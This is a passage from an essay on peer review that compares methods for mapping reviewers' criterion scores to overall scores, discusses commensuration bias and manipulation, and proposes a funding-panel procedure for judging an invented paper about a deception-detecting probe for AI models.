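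The conference then replaces each reviewer's overall score with the one the mapping gives for that reviewer's criterion scores. If Ruth and Peter both give a paper 5 for soundness and 1 for importance, they get the same overall score, even if they would weight the criteria differently. If Peter instead gives it 2 for soundness because of a flaw, his overall score will usually still be lower than Ruth's. The method therefore removes disagreements about weights but not disagreements about flaws, which someone can then check.

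Since nobody knows the correct mapping, Noothigattu and colleagues chose p and q by asking which settings satisfy three axioms:

- **Consensus:** if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the mapping gives it that score.
- **Efficiency:** if paper A's overall scores, sorted from high to low, are each at least as high as B's, the mapping doesn't put A below B.
- **Strategyproofness:** reviewers can't bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting their overall scores.

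They proved that only p = q = 1 satisfies all three, in a setting where everyone reviews every paper and agrees on its criteria scores. Each paper then gets the median of its overall scores. (With an even number of reviewers, it gets the lower of the two middle scores.)

Other values of p and q can reward misreporting or rank a paper above one with better scores. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0. If q is above 1, the paper gets 0.5, and the reviewer who wanted 1 can get it by reporting 2. With p = 2 and q = 1, a paper with scores of 2, 0 and 0 can get 0.25 while one with scores of 1, 0 and 0 gets 0.30.

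Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. Its selection overlapped 79.2% with the papers the conference had accepted, so it would have replaced about one accepted paper in five. They believe their selection is better because it represents the community's opinion, but we can't tell from the overlap whether the replacements were better papers.

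### Objections to a learned mapping

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that medians miss clear differences between papers. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8, and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both get an 8. They would require a paper to rank strictly higher if it matches or beats the other on every score and beats it on at least one. But they prove that no continuous method can satisfy this requirement along with consensus and strategyproofness, so an organizer must choose between detecting such differences and preventing manipulation.

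Their more serious objection is to the assumption that reviewers agree on the criteria scores. Without it, the three axioms fail for every setting they considered, including p = q = 1. Rewriting the axioms to account for the criteria scores restores consensus and efficiency, but not strategyproofness.

The method also becomes discontinuous, so a tiny change in one score can have a large effect. Suppose a form has a single criterion, and one reviewer gives paper A 6.9 on it and 8 overall. Two others each give paper B 7.0 on it and 5 overall. A monotonic mapping can't turn 6.9 into 8 and 7.0 into 5, so the best fit lowers A's 8 to 5. If A's reviewer had given it 7.1 on the criterion, its overall score would have stayed at 8.

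How much influence a single review can have depends on how many score combinations the form allows compared with the number of reviews. IJCAI reviewers scored five criteria from 1 to 10, which allows 100,000 combinations, far more than the number of reviews, so one unusual review could have a lot of influence. ICLR, the machine learning conference, asks for three scores from 1 to 4, which allows only 64 combinations. It had 75,859 reviews in 2026, an average of more than 1,000 per combination, so a single reviewer should usually make little difference.

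Barceló and colleagues sketch an alternative in which organizers fit a weighted sum to each reviewer and then combine the weights. This makes the method continuous, but it requires more reviews per person. With five criteria and a constant, each reviewer's sum has six unknowns. About 40% of the IJCAI reviewers in the data wrote five reviews or fewer, which is too few to determine them.

Reviewers may not use weighted sums anyway. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, developed a method that can learn any monotonic mapping but can also fall back on a weighted sum. It minimizes

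average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²

where g is a weighted sum plus a constant. The first average measures how badly f fits the reviews, and the second how far f is from a weighted sum. If λ is zero, f can be any monotonic mapping, and as λ grows, f approaches a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah choose λ by fitting the mapping to three quarters of the reviews and testing it on the rest. Because they square the gaps, they give up the protection against manipulation that comes with p = q = 1. Their aim is to describe reviewers' preferences accurately.

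For ICLR 2026, the best λ was zero, and a weighted sum predicted the overall score least accurately. One extra point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall score when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. We would expect this if reviewers think importance is worth little without soundness. Contribution, the criterion closest to importance, accounted for 47% of the criteria's power to predict the overall score.

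Kitch and Shah also proved that fitting a weighted sum to such preferences can get the order of importance backwards. The analysis of the National Institutes of Health used regression, so its figures may not show exactly how much reviewers cared about innovation.

Kitch and Shah estimate that 16% of ICLR's decisions would change if every reviewer used the community's mapping. Their model accepts the papers with the highest average scores, whereas at ICLR people make the final decisions. Some of the effect may also come from rounding, because ICLR reviewers could give only even scores from 0 to 10. If the mapping's scores were evenly spread, a reviewer who agreed perfectly with the mapping and rounded to the nearest even number would still differ from it by about 0.5 on average, compared with the actual average gap of 0.9.

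*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) used a similar gap to measure subjectivity at NeurIPS 2022. The gap averaged 0.40 for reviews of papers, after their scores were converted to a seven-point scale, and 0.45 for ratings of those reviews. It also includes anything a reviewer noticed that the criteria don't cover, so it doesn't measure only differences in how reviewers weight the criteria.

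### Should a dissenter accept the community's weights?

Kitch and Shah define commensuration bias as the gap between a reviewer's overall score and the community's mapping. Lee instead asks whether the weights serve the goals of science. A whole community could therefore be biased in Lee's sense even if every reviewer's score matched the mapping. She cites a survey in which 72% of social science editors considered new effects more important than successful replications, although science needs replications to correct its errors. A mapping learned from reviewers with the same preference would lower the scores that replications received from any reviewer who gave them the weight they deserve.

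The strongest reason for reviewers to use the same mapping from criterion scores to a verdict is fairness to authors, since a paper's acceptance shouldn't depend on which reviewer it gets. A conference may also ask reviewers to apply its policy instead of their own, and a reviewer who agrees would then be making a mistake by using different weights. Fairness is a reason to have a common policy, but that policy doesn't have to be the community's average. A fund for preventing catastrophes should choose weights that serve that purpose, even if most reviewers would prefer others.

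If reviewers share a goal, the average of their weights may be evidence of which weights serve it. Whether it is good evidence depends on whether most reviewers are right more often than not, and reviewers rarely find out what their weights led to. If they have different goals and no goal is correct, a reviewer who disagrees with the average can learn from it what other people want, but it doesn't show that she is wrong.

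A median can also leave a large minority with no influence. Suppose 55% of reviewers give a sound but unimportant paper a 4, and 45% give it a 2. The mapping will give every such paper a 4. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that organizers could learn separate mappings for groups such as theoretical and applied researchers. Someone would then have to choose the mapping for a paper like the invented one, which has both a theorem and an experiment.

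Some variety in weights may also be useful. Lee notes that a community might reach its goals most efficiently if its reviewers are partial in different ways, and a single mapping would remove that variety. In *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Heesen (2019) argues from social choice theory that reviewers can't avoid commensuration bias in many situations, especially with grant proposals.

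It seems best to use a learned mapping to find unusual reviews, then ask the reviewers about them. The organizers of AAAI 2022 used Noothigattu and colleagues' method to identify reviews with significant commensuration bias. Kitch and Shah accept that reviewers can have valid reasons to depart from the mapping. If Peter gives the probe paper high criteria scores and a low overall score, he may have an unusual view of what matters, or he may have noticed a danger that the form didn't cover. An editor can find out which by asking him, but not by automatically replacing his score.

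### A procedure for the probe paper

An editor or funder could handle the six statements about the invented paper as follows.

| Statement | What to ask reviewers for | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The theorem follows | Any step that fails | Check the step, or the whole proof in Lean |
| 2. The 94% is real | Any sign of leaked labels or repeated tries | Rerun the experiment without the suspected cause |
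| 3. It detects deception | A definition, and cases that would test it | Report the result under each disputed definition |
| 4. It would work on more capable models | A probability, for agreed models and an agreed error rate | Average the forecasts, with more weight for better records |
| 5. The result is important | The probability of the threat, and separately the value of averting it | Average the probabilities, and list the values |
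| 6. The direction deserves more funding | Other projects the money could support | Calculate the answer under each set of values |

The factual checks come first because they may end the discussion. If the 94% falls to 55% once someone removes the leaked labels, the panel doesn't need to decide how much future people matter.

Forecasts should be probabilities because yes-or-no answers lose too much information. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a probe will work on more capable models and a 60% chance that companies will use it. She would answer yes to both questions, but if the two are independent, the chance of both is only 36%.

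To illustrate the last two rows, suppose Ruth, Peter and Nadia must choose between the probe and the project to stop bad medical advice. As before, the projects are equally likely to succeed, and success with the medical project is worth 5 points. Extinction counts as a loss of 20 points for people alive at the time, and Ruth adds 80 for people who would never be born. Ruth now puts the chance of extinction at 15%, Nadia at 10% and Peter at 5%. None has a better record than the others, so the panel uses the average, 10%.

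Let s be the share of Ruth's 80 points that the panel decides to count. The probe is the better choice if

0.10 × (20 + 80s) > 5

which means that s must be above 0.375. The panel now has one question to answer about values: should it give future people more than three eighths of the weight that Ruth gives them? The fund's charter may settle this. If it doesn't, and the panelists would choose 1, 0.5 and 0, they could use the median, 0.5, and fund the probe. Peter can put on record that he accepts the forecast and disagrees only about future people.

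The panel could skip the question about values if the average forecast were so low or so high that Ruth and Peter preferred the same project.

### What the procedure costs

Checking takes time that reviewers could spend on other papers. Somebody has to rerun the experiment, build test cases for deception and perhaps translate the proof into Lean. That may be worthwhile before a company relies on the probe, but not for each of 200 applications for small grants. A funder could collect ordinary scores for all of them and use the full procedure only for expensive projects, or for projects near the cutoff that reviewers disagree about.

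The numbers can also look more precise than they are. Nobody knows that extinction is exactly 20 times worse than one point of harm, and Peter might give a different figure next week. The panel should therefore try several values and see whether the decision changes. If the choice depends on whether s is 0.37 or 0.38, the projects are about equally good by the panel's own standards.

The drop in novelty ratings in Si and colleagues' experiment suggests that reviewers may not be able to judge each criterion separately. Even if a form has separate boxes, one impression can affect all the scores. The form may also have no box for what a reviewer considers most significant, so she needs room to add it.

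A panel that states its weights is easier to criticize. If it gives future people half the weight Ruth would, Ruth can call that callous, and people harmed by bad medical advice can object that half is too much. An unexplained average of 3.0 attracts less criticism, but it also depends on somebody's weights. Lee quotes the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who call commensuration "deeply political, and too important to be left implicit".

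Fixed weights also give reviewers a reason to misreport their scores on individual criteria. Suppose the editor of the paper at the start of this section announces that soundness counts for 80% and importance for 20%. Peter thinks the paper is sound but doesn't want it published. His honest scores of 5 for soundness and 1 for importance give it 4.2, but if he lowers soundness to 2, the total falls to 1.8. It now looks as if Peter found a flaw in the paper, when he actually disagrees with the weights. The editor will discover this only if she asks him what the flaw is.
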